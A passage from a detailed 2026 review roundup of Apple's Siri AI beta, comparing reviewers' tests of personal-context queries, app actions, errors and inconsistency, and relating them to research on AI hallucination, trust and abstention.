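The photo tools are the best support for Velasco's broader claim about Apple. He used Reframe many times, including on photos not taken with an iPhone, and changed the angle of a photo of a BMW 7 Series to show more of the car's side. He had not seen anything like Reframe on another smartphone. Clean Up removed a crowd from behind the technology executive Panos Panay and filled in a hidden part of his jacket. Velasco regularly tests competing phones, so his view of Reframe carries some weight. It supports the idea that Apple was ahead in one kind of photo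 editing, though not in AI generally.

The July article adds two clear successes for Siri AI, the Instagram hashtags and the note in the car. It doesn't revisit the beach background, the infographic or the incomplete reminder, so readers can't tell whether later betas fixed them. Velasco calls Siri AI "more reliable" in a heading, but he gives no count of successful and failed attempts in either article.

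Between June and July, Velasco's basis for comparison changed more than his evidence did. In June, he tested whether Siri AI could replace Gemini by giving it jobs he already gave to Gemini. In July, he was reviewing an iPhone update and mostly compared iOS 27 with the previous version. Siri AI could be a huge improvement on the old Siri and still be far behind Gemini, as he acknowledges in July when he writes that it "still has some catching up to do". Anyone deciding whether to give up Gemini for Siri AI would do better to rely on his June verdict, because he did not test that choice again in July.

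## Gizmodo and Six Colors: a month of daily use

Raymond Wong reviewed Siri AI for Gizmodo on 13 July, the day the public beta came out. He had used it every day for just over a month, starting with the first developer beta, and wrote that he could no longer imagine using his phone without it. The same day, Dan Moren wrote in *First Look*, on the Apple news site Six Colors, that Siri AI largely delivered what Apple had promised, though a couple of years late. He had also spent more than a month with the beta.

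Both reviews are favourable but describe mistakes by Siri AI. The two men's requests came from their daily lives, which makes them more realistic than planned tests but harder to compare. Neither man counted how often Siri AI succeeded, so the reviews show what kinds of error occurred but give little indication of how common they were.

Wong used an iPhone Air, one of the phones with Apple's larger on-phone model. He also carried a personal iPhone 16 Pro that still ran iOS 26, and when he picked it up by accident, he felt "knocked back to the stone age". He needed about two weeks of trial and error to learn what Siri AI could and couldn't do, so someone who tried it for an afternoon might well have been less impressed.

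### Personal questions

Wong asked Siri AI what kinds of food his girlfriend liked, though he had never told it who she was. It answered from his notes and from messages she had sent him when they started dating, and added that she doesn't like salad.

This was a much harder search than Smith's for "Black Clover" because the request contained no distinctive keyword. Siri AI had to identify the person he meant, collect remarks from two apps and separate her tastes from his. Wong could easily judge the answer because he knew what she liked.

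He then asked for details of the flight he was taking to London the following week, and Siri AI gave him the correct departure and arrival times. He admits he could have found them in the Mail app, but he hates scrolling through long emails.

Moren asked Siri AI about a pool party his wife had mentioned in a text, and it told him the date and who would be there. One guest's name was ambiguous, but Siri AI identified the right person from the name of the guest's partner, which appeared nearby in the message.

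Moren's best experience with Siri AI came on a long drive alone. He wanted to hear an older episode of *The Rest Is History*, a podcast he didn't subscribe to, but he couldn't remember the episode's title. Through CarPlay, he asked for the episode about the American Revolution. After a moment, Siri AI said it had found one, and played it when he said "Play that". Moren writes that he would never have tried this with the old Siri. The task suits a voice assistant because a driver can't safely search through a list of episodes, and playing the wrong one would have done little harm.

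Most of the personal information in these examples was in Apple's own apps. Wong names Notes, Messages and Mail, and Moren uses Apple's Mail every day and has more than 144,000 messages in his inbox. Given Smith's trouble with Gmail, Siri AI will probably work less well for people who keep their information in other companies' apps than it did for these two reviewers.

### The web and the camera

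Wong was enthusiastic about personal context, but he mostly used Siri AI to look things up, as he would with ChatGPT. It found him a shrimp scampi recipe, which he could read without visiting the website and seeing its adverts. It also summarised how the basketball player Jalen Brunson led the New York Knicks to their first championship in 53 years, and included a short chart of statistics from Wikipedia.

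While watching a clip from the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle* on his MacBook, he photographed the screen with the Camera app's Siri mode. Siri AI correctly identified the actor as Tania Raymonde, and he then asked about her recent roles. Velasco had found in June that Siri AI often handled follow-up questions about camera images poorly, so this exchange is slight evidence to the contrary.

Moren had similar results. Siri AI identified a film from a still in a cinema's brochure and helped him work out which model of Ikea curtain rod he had, though it had failed with Smith's Ikea cup. It also gave him the results of the Boston Red Sox's last ten games, which he briefly thought were wrong.

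Other chatbots could do most of this. Wong mainly found Siri AI more convenient, because he no longer had to unlock the phone and open an AI app before asking. He also noticed that it took some facts from websites he wouldn't consider reputable.

### The Father's Day request

Wong's most ambitious request was a single voice command asking Siri AI to find things his father liked and then draft an email to his mother suggesting that they buy one for Father's Day.

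| Part of the request | Result |
|---|---|
| Find things his father likes | Siri AI found that Wong had considered AirPods 4 as a gift |
| Draft an email suggesting the purchase | Siri AI wrote a draft |
| Direct the email to his mother | Siri AI missed this part |

The first result isn't exactly what Wong asked for. It was a gift he had considered, which shows what he thought his father might like, and he may have decided against it. Still, a specific gift idea was probably more useful to him than a list of his father's interests. Siri AI also carried the result over to the next step without further instructions.

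Wong writes that Siri AI missed the part about sending the email to his mother. Since he had asked only for a draft, he probably means that it left the recipient blank. This was odd, because his mother's address should have been easier to find than a gift for his father. Apple had also listed drafting an email from scratch as one of Siri AI's abilities across apps. Siri AI evidently did create the draft, so the model most likely missed one detail of a long request.

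Language models in general have trouble with requests of this kind. *SPIEval* (Ye, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, not including Siri AI, on 250 tasks that depended on personal records scattered across ten simulated phone apps. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 57.3 percent of all tasks but only 32.7 percent of those that combined several requests in one instruction.

The researchers then gave the models all the relevant records at the start, so they no longer had to search. Average accuracy on the combined requests was still only 45.7 percent. Splitting up an instruction and carrying out every part is therefore a separate difficulty that a better search index would not remove. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date.

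Ye and colleagues counted a task as completed only if every detail was right, and by that standard the Father's Day email failed. Wong called it impressive because Siri AI had done most of the work. His standard makes more sense for a draft than for a request that Siri AI carries out without showing him the result, because he would have read the draft before sending it and could have added a recipient in a few seconds.

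A blank recipient is also one of the safer mistakes, because Wong would have noticed an empty address line at once but might have overlooked the name of another relative. When the three strongest models in *SPIEval* failed, they filled in a required detail incorrectly in 79 percent of cases and left one out in only 6 percent.

Father's Day fell on 21 June in 2026. If Wong made the request in time to buy a present, he was using one of the earliest betas, and he doesn't mention repeating the request on a later one.

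### Actions that stopped short

Wong had less success when he tried to get Siri AI to operate the phone. When he asked it to rotate a photo to the left, it opened the crop tool and told him he could rotate the photo himself.

Apple's list of what Siri AI can do in apps includes rotating a photo left, so a missing App Intents action doesn't explain this failure. Either Siri AI chose the wrong action or the right one did not yet work in the beta. When he asked to see the phone's free storage, Siri AI only told him which menus to tap in Settings. A missing action is a more likely explanation in that case.

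In both cases Siri AI reported what it hadn't done, and Wong needed only a few extra taps. But these tasks are already quick to do by hand, so an assistant that does half the job saves almost no time.

Siri AI also had trouble displaying photos. Whenever Wong asked for pictures of himself with his sisters, it named both sisters correctly but showed black space where the pictures should have been. That consistency suggests a display bug in unfinished software rather than a misunderstanding. Smith had a similar problem with the Siri app, which showed no thumbnails for the images he uploaded.

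The other fault was that Siri AI mistook Wong's girlfriend for his sister a few times when he asked for group photos. It had identified her correctly when he asked about food, so it evidently did not use the same information for every request. Families and couples appear together in similar pictures, so a model that infers relationships from them will sometimes be wrong.

Moren had mixed results with the other AI features that act on the user's behalf. Siri AI added a flight to his calendar from a web page he was viewing. But when he used a separate new feature to type an event into the Calendar app in plain language, the app put it on the wrong day and ignored the time zone. He found that describing a shortcut worked well for simple automations but went wrong more often as they became complex, which tempers Smith's praise for the same feature.

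Moren also tried the agent in the Passwords app. It selected 18 compromised passwords as ones it should be able to change, and it changed 5. This result, one of the few counts in the July reviews, suggests that such agents were not yet a reliable way to work around missing integrations.

### The neighbour's message

The most revealing failure Moren reported came after he asked Siri AI when his neighbour had said they would be back from holiday. Siri AI found the right text but told him the message contained no return date, although it did.

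To answer a question like this, Siri AI has to find the message in its index, and then a language model has to read it and pick out the answer. Here, Siri AI found the message, but the model didn't read it correctly. Both steps worked for Moren with the pool party, so the fault wasn't a general inability to read dates in messages.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, separated these two steps by giving each model a passage that was certain to contain the answer, so any failure had to come from the reading. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the exact answer to only 14.6 percent of the questions it could not answer without help. In 24 percent of its failures with these passages, it hedged or declined to answer.

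Those were older models answering questions about Wikipedia, and a text message is usually much simpler, so the percentages don't apply to Siri AI. But the experiment helps explain the fault, and it means Apple could greatly improve the index without fixing the fault.

The error matters more than a failed search would have. If Siri AI had said it couldn't find a message from the neighbour, Moren would have had a reason to open Messages and look. Instead, it made a false statement about what the message contained, which sounds like the result of a careful check and gives the user a reason not to look. Someone who had agreed to water the neighbour's plants might then text to ask for a date they already had, or guess.

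The mistake is also hard to recognise as a hallucination, because Siri AI falsely claimed there was no date rather than inventing one. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* reports never catching Siri AI inventing an answer, but that kind of check can miss a false claim that there is nothing to find.

### Confident errors or refusals

The old Siri could not have answered the question about the neighbour. Moren describes its habit of "shrugging" at things it couldn't do, and asks whether Siri AI's occasional confident errors are better or worse. He isn't sure there is an easy answer. He calls the change a shift in how people deal with computers and wants to see how they adapt. He attributes some of the errors to beta software but thinks others are normal for any chatbot built on a language model.

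Wong gives the more enthusiastic review but is also more uneasy. He keeps worrying that Siri AI will one day tell him something false, and that he will trust it blindly and suffer for it.

He does think Siri AI is less likely to hallucinate than other chatbots when it draws on Mail, Messages and Notes. This is plausible, because the model has a real document to work from, but he gives no comparison to support it. The neighbour error came from this kind of request, and his own example of the girlfriend and the sister also involved personal data.

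*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess when they are uncertain partly because the usual training and tests reward it, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a question blank. This may explain the wrong relative better than the missing date. Telling Moren that the message gave no date was closer to leaving the question blank, except that Siri AI presented the lack of a date as a fact about the message.

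Wong's fear of trusting a wrong answer has some experimental support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either always for the correct answer or always for a wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time.

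An iPhone owner who asks about a forgotten message is in much the same position as the people who got no feedback. The owner doesn't know the answer and may never find out that a reasonable-sounding one was wrong. Moren and Wong could report errors because they were reviewing the assistant and knew or checked the answers. An owner who isn't testing Siri AI would probably catch fewer errors.

The comparison has limits. The assistants in the experiment were told to argue for a position in a conversation, which Jones and colleagues found substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint. A short reply from Siri AI is closer to the hint. The experiment's questions were also mostly about physics and probability, where few people feel sure of themselves.

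*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that come closer to Moren's question. Participants could answer "I don't know", but those with access to AI advice mostly stopped doing so. They gave answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident about them. Paying people for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The advice in these experiments was usually wrong, which Siri AI's answers apparently are not. But the results suggest that the old Siri's refusals were useful because they left users aware that they still didn't have an answer.

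Refusals can also frustrate users, according to earlier studies cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable more willing to accept the rest, but it tended to have the opposite effect on those who felt less knowledgeable.

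So the people who most need help may also be the most put off by an assistant that declines to answer. With personal data, the same owner can know the answer to one question and need help with another. Wong knew who his sister was and could laugh off the mistake, but owners lack that knowledge when they ask about a message they have forgotten.

The old Siri's refusals also discouraged people from asking. Moren would not have tried the podcast, pool party or curtain rod requests on it, and he thinks Apple's biggest challenge may be persuading people who gave up on Siri to use it for more than timers and the weather. If Siri AI became much more cautious, it would lose some of those correct answers along with the false ones.

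For a question like the one about the neighbour, one confident error is worse than one refusal. Whether Siri AI is the better assistant overall depends on how many correct answers it gives for each false one, and neither reviewer provides that number. Apple could make errors easier to catch without making Siri AI refuse more often. When Siri AI makes a claim about a message, it could show that message next to its answer so the owner can check it at a glance. That would help less in a car, where Moren had his best experience.

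### Timers, music and lights

Moren found that the language model had mostly not made Siri worse at the simple things people already used it for. Setting timers, playing media, adding reminders and controlling smart home devices were "no worse than under old Siri".

This matters for anyone deciding whether to update, because many people used the old Siri for little else. As far as he could tell, the phone handled these requests itself instead of sending them to a server. He doesn't say how he checked, so this is best read as an informed guess.

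Some owners had a different experience after the autumn release. On 24 September, the blogger davep (2026) wrote in *Siri is broken* that setting timers and reminders by voice on a watch, which used to be almost instant, now took about 20 seconds when it worked at all. In November, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) reported complaints about lists and smart home commands.

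These accounts don't show that Moren was wrong in July. He was reviewing the iPhone, and Apple had left Siri AI out of the first test version of its watch software, so he could easily have missed a fault on the watch. But his finding covers only one person's phone and home, and smart home equipment varies widely.

### The Siri app and the writing prompt

Moren liked that the Siri app doesn't save a conversation for every basic command, because he didn't want to see a dozen records of his five-minute tea timer. Smith had praised the same decision.

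He was less satisfied with the rest of the app, which he called "pretty barebones". It lets users search, pin, rename and delete conversations, but it puts quick factual questions in the same list as long exchanges. His question about the average height of Norway's World Cup team appeared alongside a request for help building a news feed for a website. He also had to delete several blank conversations and would have liked a filter for finding them.

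The problem will grow for anyone who keeps conversations for a year or forever instead of the default 30 days. Wong had no such complaint and found the app handy for recalling earlier chats. He added that deleting a conversation doesn't make Siri AI less capable, though it may take longer to answer the same question because it has to search the phone's data again.

Moren's other criticism was of Write with Siri. Apple had made the feature much more prominent in the second developer beta, according to iThinkDiff's *iOS 27 Beta 2 Puts Write with Siri Right on Your Keyboard*. Users had previously reached Apple's writing tools by selecting text and opening a menu. Now a prompt appeared above the keyboard in any empty text field.

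Moren, who is happy to write his own messages and emails, found the prompt "a little bit aggressive". It shrinks to an icon once the user starts typing, but he saw no way to turn it off without turning off Siri altogether. Smith had welcomed the feature, and an option to hide the prompt would have suited both reviewers.

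## MacStories: a test by a heavy user of AI agents

Federico Viticci, the founder of the Apple site MacStories, used Siri AI for about as long as Wong and Moren but found many more faults. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026), published on 13 July, he called it a much better Siri that would probably be a massive success, but wrote that it was probably not for him, at least for now.

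His article is the most detailed critical test from that month, and most of the failures he reports were in Apple's own apps, including Notes, Mail, Music, Photos and Reminders. Missing support from other companies can't explain those failures, though it could explain the trouble Smith had with Gmail and Velasco had with DoorDash.

### Trying to replace Codex

Viticci works every day with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Two weeks earlier, in MacStories' *Headless Macs and Hamstrung iPads* (2026), he described keeping Codex open on his MacBook Pro for most of the day. It had created more than 3,500 automations for Apple's Shortcuts app while other sessions built an app and trained a model. It also managed his reminders and organised the sources for his iOS 27 review.

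He spent his first couple of weeks with Siri AI trying to convince himself that it could replace Codex, and later decided this was the wrong approach. Codex can open files, run programs and control the screen of a Mac, sometimes for hours at a time, whereas Siri AI can run only the actions that apps have declared. By the end of June he already doubted it would match a desktop agent.

Most of the requests in Viticci's article, such as listing overdue reminders or finding a link in a note, are much simpler than the work done by Codex, which had about five million weekly users by his figure. Few iPhone owners would expect Siri AI to do that work. Viticci's experience with agents didn't cause Siri AI's failures, though it may have made him less patient with them.

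Viticci lives in Italy, where Apple had said Siri AI would not initially come to the iPhone. A November MacStories post, apparently by Viticci, says he has access because he uses an American Apple account and has set his region to the United States. If he used the same account and region in July, the EU block probably depended on those settings and not on the phone's location. He doesn't say which phone he used, but he praises the expressive voices, so it probably had 12 GB of memory.

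### Where Siri AI beat ChatGPT

Viticci was walking to dinner in Gaeta, a coastal town south of Rome, when he saw a huge ship docked in front of the restaurant. He held down Camera Control, the iPhone's camera button, and took a photo. A few seconds later, Siri AI correctly identified it as the *Palinuro*, a three-masted Italian Navy training ship.

He estimated that the whole exchange took about five seconds and would have taken 20 to 30 with ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, he would have had to take the picture, start a new conversation, upload the image and ask a question. Siri AI spared him most of those steps, so the estimates don't show that Apple's model is faster. He later continued the conversation in the Siri app, where he asked about the ship's history.

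His request on the way home was harder. Google Maps had taken him to Gaeta along narrow mountain roads, and Apple Maps suggested the same roads for the return to Rome. Without leaving Maps, he typed that he disliked the route and wanted to use the Autostrada, the Italian motorway, as much as possible. He asked whether he could drive further south to another entrance, even if it took longer. Siri AI suggested joining the A1 motorway at Cassino or Capua and built a route he could open in Maps. He took the Cassino entrance and found the drive more comfortable.

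This was a good use of a language model, because a dislike of mountain roads is hard to express in a map app's settings. But Siri AI made a small mistake that Viticci doesn't mention. It told him to head slightly south towards Cassino, which is north-east of Gaeta. It may have repeated the "south" in his question.

Viticci adds that Siri AI handled a mix of Italian and English, though it officially supported only English. But apart from place names, the request he quotes contains only one Italian word, "Autostrada", so it is a weak test of this.

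Siri AI could also retrieve the tasks in two particular sections of a Reminders list, although it included one task from another section. Viticci notes that Claude is less flexible here because it connects to Reminders through EventKit, an older and more limited Apple framework.

Viticci used Siri to create a note in seconds in Drafts, a third-party note-taking app whose developer, Greg Pierce, had added early support for Siri AI. So third-party apps could work with Siri AI in July if their developers had prepared them, at least for a simple action. Some other apps also seemed to work but others didn't, and Viticci couldn't tell why.

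He also liked Siri AI for more routine uses. It could often handle several requests in one command, such as setting multiple timers, and its new voices were excellent at reading out notifications. Swiping down from the Dynamic Island gave him a search box in every app, which he had wanted for years.

### Notes, links and an old email

When Viticci asked for the notes in a particular folder, Siri AI returned an empty list. When he asked for a link from a note, it incorrectly reported that the note had no links. Moren had independently run into the same kind of error with his neighbour's message, so the error was probably not a fluke.

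Viticci also wanted to know when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer. He knew the answer was in an issue of the site's newsletter in his Mail app. Siri AI found only a general mention of a colleague recharging after a break. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, found the answer in one minute and listed the weeks.

The comparison somewhat favours ChatGPT Work, because an agent can spend that minute trying different searches and reading several emails, while Apple designed Siri AI mainly for quick answers. But Viticci needed a date, so a faster reply without one didn't save him any time.

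In general, Siri AI reliably found recent texts for him but struggled with older ones. For Wong, though, it answered a question about food partly from messages his girlfriend had sent when they started dating, so a message's age can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the request or the number of similar messages may matter too.

### Actions that Siri AI could not combine

Siri AI told Viticci that it couldn't get the songs from a playlist. He also asked it to get his latest screenshot from Photos and frame it with Apple Frames, a shortcut he maintains that places a picture of a device around a screenshot. Siri AI chose an older screenshot, then said it couldn't do the two actions in sequence.

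Viticci repeated the request but asked for the screenshot to go to the clipboard instead. This time Siri AI asked him to confirm the action, and after he did, it said it couldn't do it. The request for confirmation had falsely implied that it could. Viticci writes that Siri AI hallucinates abilities it doesn't have.

Framing a screenshot is harder than setting several timers because the second step depends on the first. Siri AI has to find the right image and then pass it to another app. If one timer fails, the others can still run.

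Wong's Father's Day request also had steps that depended on earlier ones, and Siri AI carried its gift idea over into the draft. But the idea was text, which a language model can write again. Passing an image between apps may have been harder, though one request from each reviewer isn't enough to establish where the limit was.

### Different answers to the same question

Viticci considered inconsistency the biggest problem. Sometimes he asked a question by voice and got an error, then typed the same question a few seconds later and got an answer. But when he asked for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, his typed request produced an EP from two years earlier, while his spoken one produced the right song.

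These results don't show that either method is better. The second attempt might have succeeded with either one, and he would have had to repeat each version several times to find out. The results also make the other July reviews harder to interpret, since most reviewers seem to have tried each request only once. On a second attempt, Smith might have found his Tiki cup or failed to find his passport photos.

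Viticci had trouble with Reminders in the first two developer betas. It began working in the third but still made mistakes. When he asked for tasks due that day, Siri AI listed the same tasks twice. He attributed this to having connected Reminders to Calendar, so Siri AI probably received each task from both apps.

When he asked for his overdue tasks, Siri AI left some out. After he objected, it apologised and then shortened the list again. This is more serious than the duplicates, which are annoying but easy to notice. A user who trusts a shortened list could miss a deadline, and would have to open Reminders to discover the mistake.

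Viticci thought this behaviour would be familiar to anyone who had used Google's Gemini models, and he connected it to Apple's use of Gemini outputs in training. That connection is an inference, and he doesn't report giving Gemini the same request. A model trained on another model's answers can reproduce some of its behaviour, but the Reminders action or the display could also have cut the list short.

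### Errors without an explanation

Siri AI still very often replied "Uh oh, something went wrong", without saying what had failed or why. Viticci noticed that the error seemed to happen more when Siri took longer to think. He suspected that Apple needed to improve the performance of its larger model on Private Cloud Compute.

That is plausible, because Apple uses Cloud Pro for the most demanding requests. But Siri AI doesn't show users which model handles a request. A long wait could also come from a web search, a slow connection or repeated searches of the phone.

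If he was right, the extra waiting may not have gained users much. In Apple's own evaluations, overall satisfaction with Cloud Pro's text answers was only about 10 percent higher than with those from AFM 3 Cloud, the everyday server model. That difference would not be worth the wait for someone who often waited and then got an error.

Siri AI doesn't show when it is spending longer on an answer, as ChatGPT and Gemini do, and it has no setting for how long it should think. Viticci accepted this simplicity as typical of Apple when everything worked, but it left him with no idea what to do when something broke.

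He had a similar problem with the Siri app's sources panel, which should list the web pages or emails behind an answer but was sometimes empty. In one case, an answer based on emails was out of date and the panel was blank. A working panel would help users catch errors like the one about the link in the note.

He called the rest of the Siri app "a bit of a mess". Scrolling stuttered, autocorrect stopped working, and letters did not appear as he typed. He couldn't select part of a reply or sort conversations into folders, and he turned off the grid view because he couldn't find anything in it.

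Apple will probably fix the stuttering and slow typing before the autumn release, since these are ordinary bugs in test software. The lack of folders and reasoning controls is a design choice. Viticci worried that some of these choices, along with deeper limitations of Siri AI, would remain for the next year.

### Personal context "never worked"

Viticci's harshest criticism was of personal context, which Apple had named as one of Siri AI's main abilities when it introduced the assistant. He wrote that it had "literally never worked" in his examples, though Wong and Moren had some of their best results with it.

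The claim is broader than his evidence, because he also says Siri AI reliably found recent texts, and Apple counts searching messages as personal context. He seems to mean that Siri AI never used private information to improve an answer, as it had for Wong. He doesn't say which requests he based the claim on, or how many.

It is unclear why his experience was so different. A month should have been plenty of time for his phone to build its index. Some of his private messages may have been in Italian, which Siri AI did not support. But MacStories publishes its newsletter in English, so language doesn't explain why Siri AI failed to find that email.

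### Whether the index can cope

These failures led Viticci to question whether the on-device index was a sound foundation for Siri AI, and whether it would work for people with dozens of apps adding data to it over many years. His early tests had not encouraged him, but he noted that Apple had until September to improve it.

The worry is reasonable because a larger collection contains more items that Siri AI could mistake for the right one. Someone with ten years of newsletters may have hundreds that mention time off, but only one with the right dates.

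But several of the failures he found probably had little to do with the size of the index. Siri AI could list the notes in a folder by getting the list from the Notes app, without comparing meanings, and could do the same for songs in a playlist. And when it wrongly said that a note contained no link, it may have found the right note and then misread it.

The old email and the older texts are better evidence for Viticci's doubt. But Siri AI could have failed to find them because they were missing from the index, the search ranked something else above them, or the model stopped searching too early. A tester could separate these causes by putting one distinctive message on both a nearly empty phone and a full one, then asking Siri AI the same question on each, but Viticci didn't do this.

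He also asked whether Apple's server models could interpret the data from the index. He observed that they did not use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. They appeared instead to receive the data in JSON, a plain structured format, though he inferred this from outside Apple. MCP also uses JSON to describe its tools and send its messages, so Apple's choice of format doesn't by itself make the data harder for a model to interpret.

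His question about scale became more important in November, when the iOS 27.3 beta let Siri AI bring up anything an app had put in the index, including content outside Apple's standard categories. Users will be able to ask about more of their data, but Siri AI will also have more items it could choose by mistake.

### The "trickle-up" argument

Viticci eventually concluded that he had been judging Siri AI by the wrong standard. He argues that Apple starts with a simple product for ordinary consumers and extends it year by year until it also suits experts, whereas new technology often starts as expensive, complicated products for experts and later reaches everyone else. Viticci links this idea to *This Is How Apple Rolls*, a 2010 piece by the Apple blogger John Gruber.

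By this argument, the first Siri AI doesn't need to match Codex. Claude and ChatGPT are very intelligent inside their own apps, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls the iPhone's operating system. Siri AI only has to handle routine tasks across the whole phone, and Apple can add harder ones later. Viticci says he isn't excusing the current flaws.

Another heavy user of Claude took much the same view in MacSparky's *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (2026). He could do far more with Claude and the tools he had connected to it, but he thought the comparison missed the point and that Siri had finally become a serious AI product. He now wanted outside developers to build for it.

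The argument explains the missing agent features better than it explains the mistakes. Apple may have left out long research tasks to keep Siri AI simple, but it can't have intended Siri AI to give an incomplete list of overdue reminders. A consumer product arguably has to get such basic requests right more often than an expert tool, because its users are less likely to check the result or work out what went wrong.

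Apple may also have had less of a strategy than the argument implies, since a company that had fallen behind could release the same product as one that chose to start small. Two weeks earlier, Viticci himself had speculated that Apple was unprepared for how quickly agents arrived, as it had been with chatbots. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) similarly described Apple as delivering what it had promised in 2024 after its rivals had moved on to agents.

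Apple's next steps fit Viticci's prediction that it would extend Siri AI. In *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (2026), he writes that the iOS 27.3 beta lets developers supply Siri AI with "skills", written instructions for combining several actions. In Apple's example, someone asks Siri to send their favourite sneakers to their partner. Siri AI finds the shoes in one app, looks up the partner in Contacts and sends the details through a messaging app. One request can chain up to 32 actions, according to a MacStories report from an Apple developer session.

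This is much closer to what Viticci had wanted in July, when Siri AI could not perform two actions in a row. It also arrived sooner than a year-by-year approach would suggest. Viticci called it a major reversal for a mid-cycle iOS 27 update, and Pierce, quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), hadn't expected it before Apple's next developer conference. But the new tools are not yet evidence that Siri AI can complete long tasks reliably.

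### The threat to free ChatGPT

Although Viticci didn't want to give up his own agents, he predicted that Siri AI would cause trouble for OpenAI if Apple delivered on its plans. He was thinking of the hundreds of millions of people who use the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.5 Instant in July. He thought Apple's models were worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, but that many people would accept a slightly weaker answer if it was easier to get.

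ChatGPT could presumably also have identified the ship in his photo as the *Palinuro*, but he would have needed several more steps. iPhone owners can reach Siri AI from almost anywhere on the phone, and it works with some of the apps they already use, so he saw little reason for a casual user to open a separate chatbot for a comparable answer.

Another experienced user, the Apple writer Benjamin Mayo, also changed his habits in this way. In *The New Siri AI*, written during the beta period, he says Siri AI was good enough to replace his everyday use of other chatbots. He turned to it first for trivia questions because it was much more convenient than opening ChatGPT. However, someone who installs a beta to try a new Siri is more likely to switch than the average ChatGPT user.

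Viticci also suggested that OpenAI's turn towards business customers was no coincidence, but he offered no evidence that Siri AI influenced it. Anthropic had already shown that businesses could be a good market for AI, so OpenAI had reason enough to pursue them without any threat from Apple.

OpenAI was also trying to become less dependent on other companies' devices. Three days before Viticci's article appeared, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stolen trade secrets while working on its own hardware for ChatGPT (Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*). OpenAI could build ChatGPT into its own device as deeply as Apple builds Siri AI into the iPhone, which would weaken the advantage on which Viticci based his prediction.

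The limits on devices, languages and regions also meant far fewer people could switch than used ChatGPT. In November, Apple explained how the daily limit would apply to Siri AI. When a user reaches it, advanced requests pause, but simple ones such as timers still work.

Viticci raised a different objection to his own prediction. He thought people in the technology industry tended to underestimate "normal people" by assuming they would accept whatever came with their phones. In his view, these users may not care about Codex, but they can tell whether an assistant is useful, and they will compare Siri AI with ChatGPT. He feared they would find Apple's first version too little, too late.

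His tests partly support this objection. Anyone would notice an unexplained error or an answer that left out the requested date, and someone who already has ChatGPT on the phone could easily go back to it. In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) still could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple knowledge query. But casual users may mostly ask simple queries, and they would be less likely to notice some of the worst mistakes he found, such as the missing reminders and the link that Siri AI said did not exist.

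## Side-by-side tests against the old Siri and Google Gemini

Viticci compared Siri AI with agents built for long tasks, which few iPhone owners use. Most owners are more likely to compare it with the Siri they already had, or with Gemini on an Android phone. Several reviewers made those comparisons between June and October 2026, but only some gave both assistants the same request and reported both answers.

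### Alarms, a payment and the World Cup

A reviewer for the consumer technology site Techlicious spent a couple of weeks comparing Siri AI with the old Siri on everyday tasks. In a July review, they called Siri AI a clear step up, mostly because it finally followed what people were saying.

The first test involved several alarms set a few minutes apart. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on the 7:30 alarm, then asked which others were set around that time. Siri AI named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36. When the reviewer said to turn those on as well, it did, which required using its previous answer to work out what "those" meant.

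The reviewer then opened Messages and asked for the latest transaction. Siri AI found a payment from earlier that day but missed a later one, which it found after the reviewer pointed out the mistake. It also answered a question about World Cup results directly, where the old Siri would have offered a card of web links, and could give the number of red cards in the game.

On-screen awareness mostly worked too. When the reviewer asked for a translation of a LinkedIn profile written largely in Mandarin, Siri AI showed a button that opened Apple's Translate app with the translation already loaded.

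Techlicious writes that the old Siri "would have lost the thread" once the reviewer stopped naming exact times, but does not report giving it the same series of requests. The prediction is probably right, but an owner who named each alarm might have done just as well with the old Siri, and perhaps a little faster, since the reviewer found Siri AI slightly slower to respond.

### The requests from Siri's 2010 demonstration

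Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) offers a better test of identical requests. The requests come from a demonstration that Siri's makers gave in 2010, before Apple bought the company. The blog's writer tried them on the Siri of the day in March 2018, and again in June 2026 on Siri AI in the first developer beta.

The old Siri always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, but Siri AI handled it without error. It also gave driving directions home in response to "Take me drunk I'm home", a scrambled sentence from the original demonstration.

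In 2018, Siri mistook the request "What's happening this weekend around here?" for a question about the news and, after two rephrasings, fell back on a web search. Given the same request, Siri AI listed the events already in the writer's calendar and then suggested a ticketed show from a marketing email, but gave no details of the show until the writer asked. When the writer followed up with "how about San Francisco?", it found events there.

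Siri AI could not book a restaurant table. In 2018, Siri once offered to make the reservation through OpenTable but otherwise returned an error. On some attempts, Siri AI said it could not book and suggested a calendar entry or a phone call. On others, it added the dinner to the calendar and then offered to call the restaurant. The second response is riskier because a user who stops there has a calendar entry but no reservation. The varying results support Viticci's complaint about inconsistency.

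The writer also asked where a current film was showing in 3D IMAX. Siri AI listed one cinema showing it in 3D and another showing it in 2D IMAX, but did not explain that neither had it in 3D IMAX.

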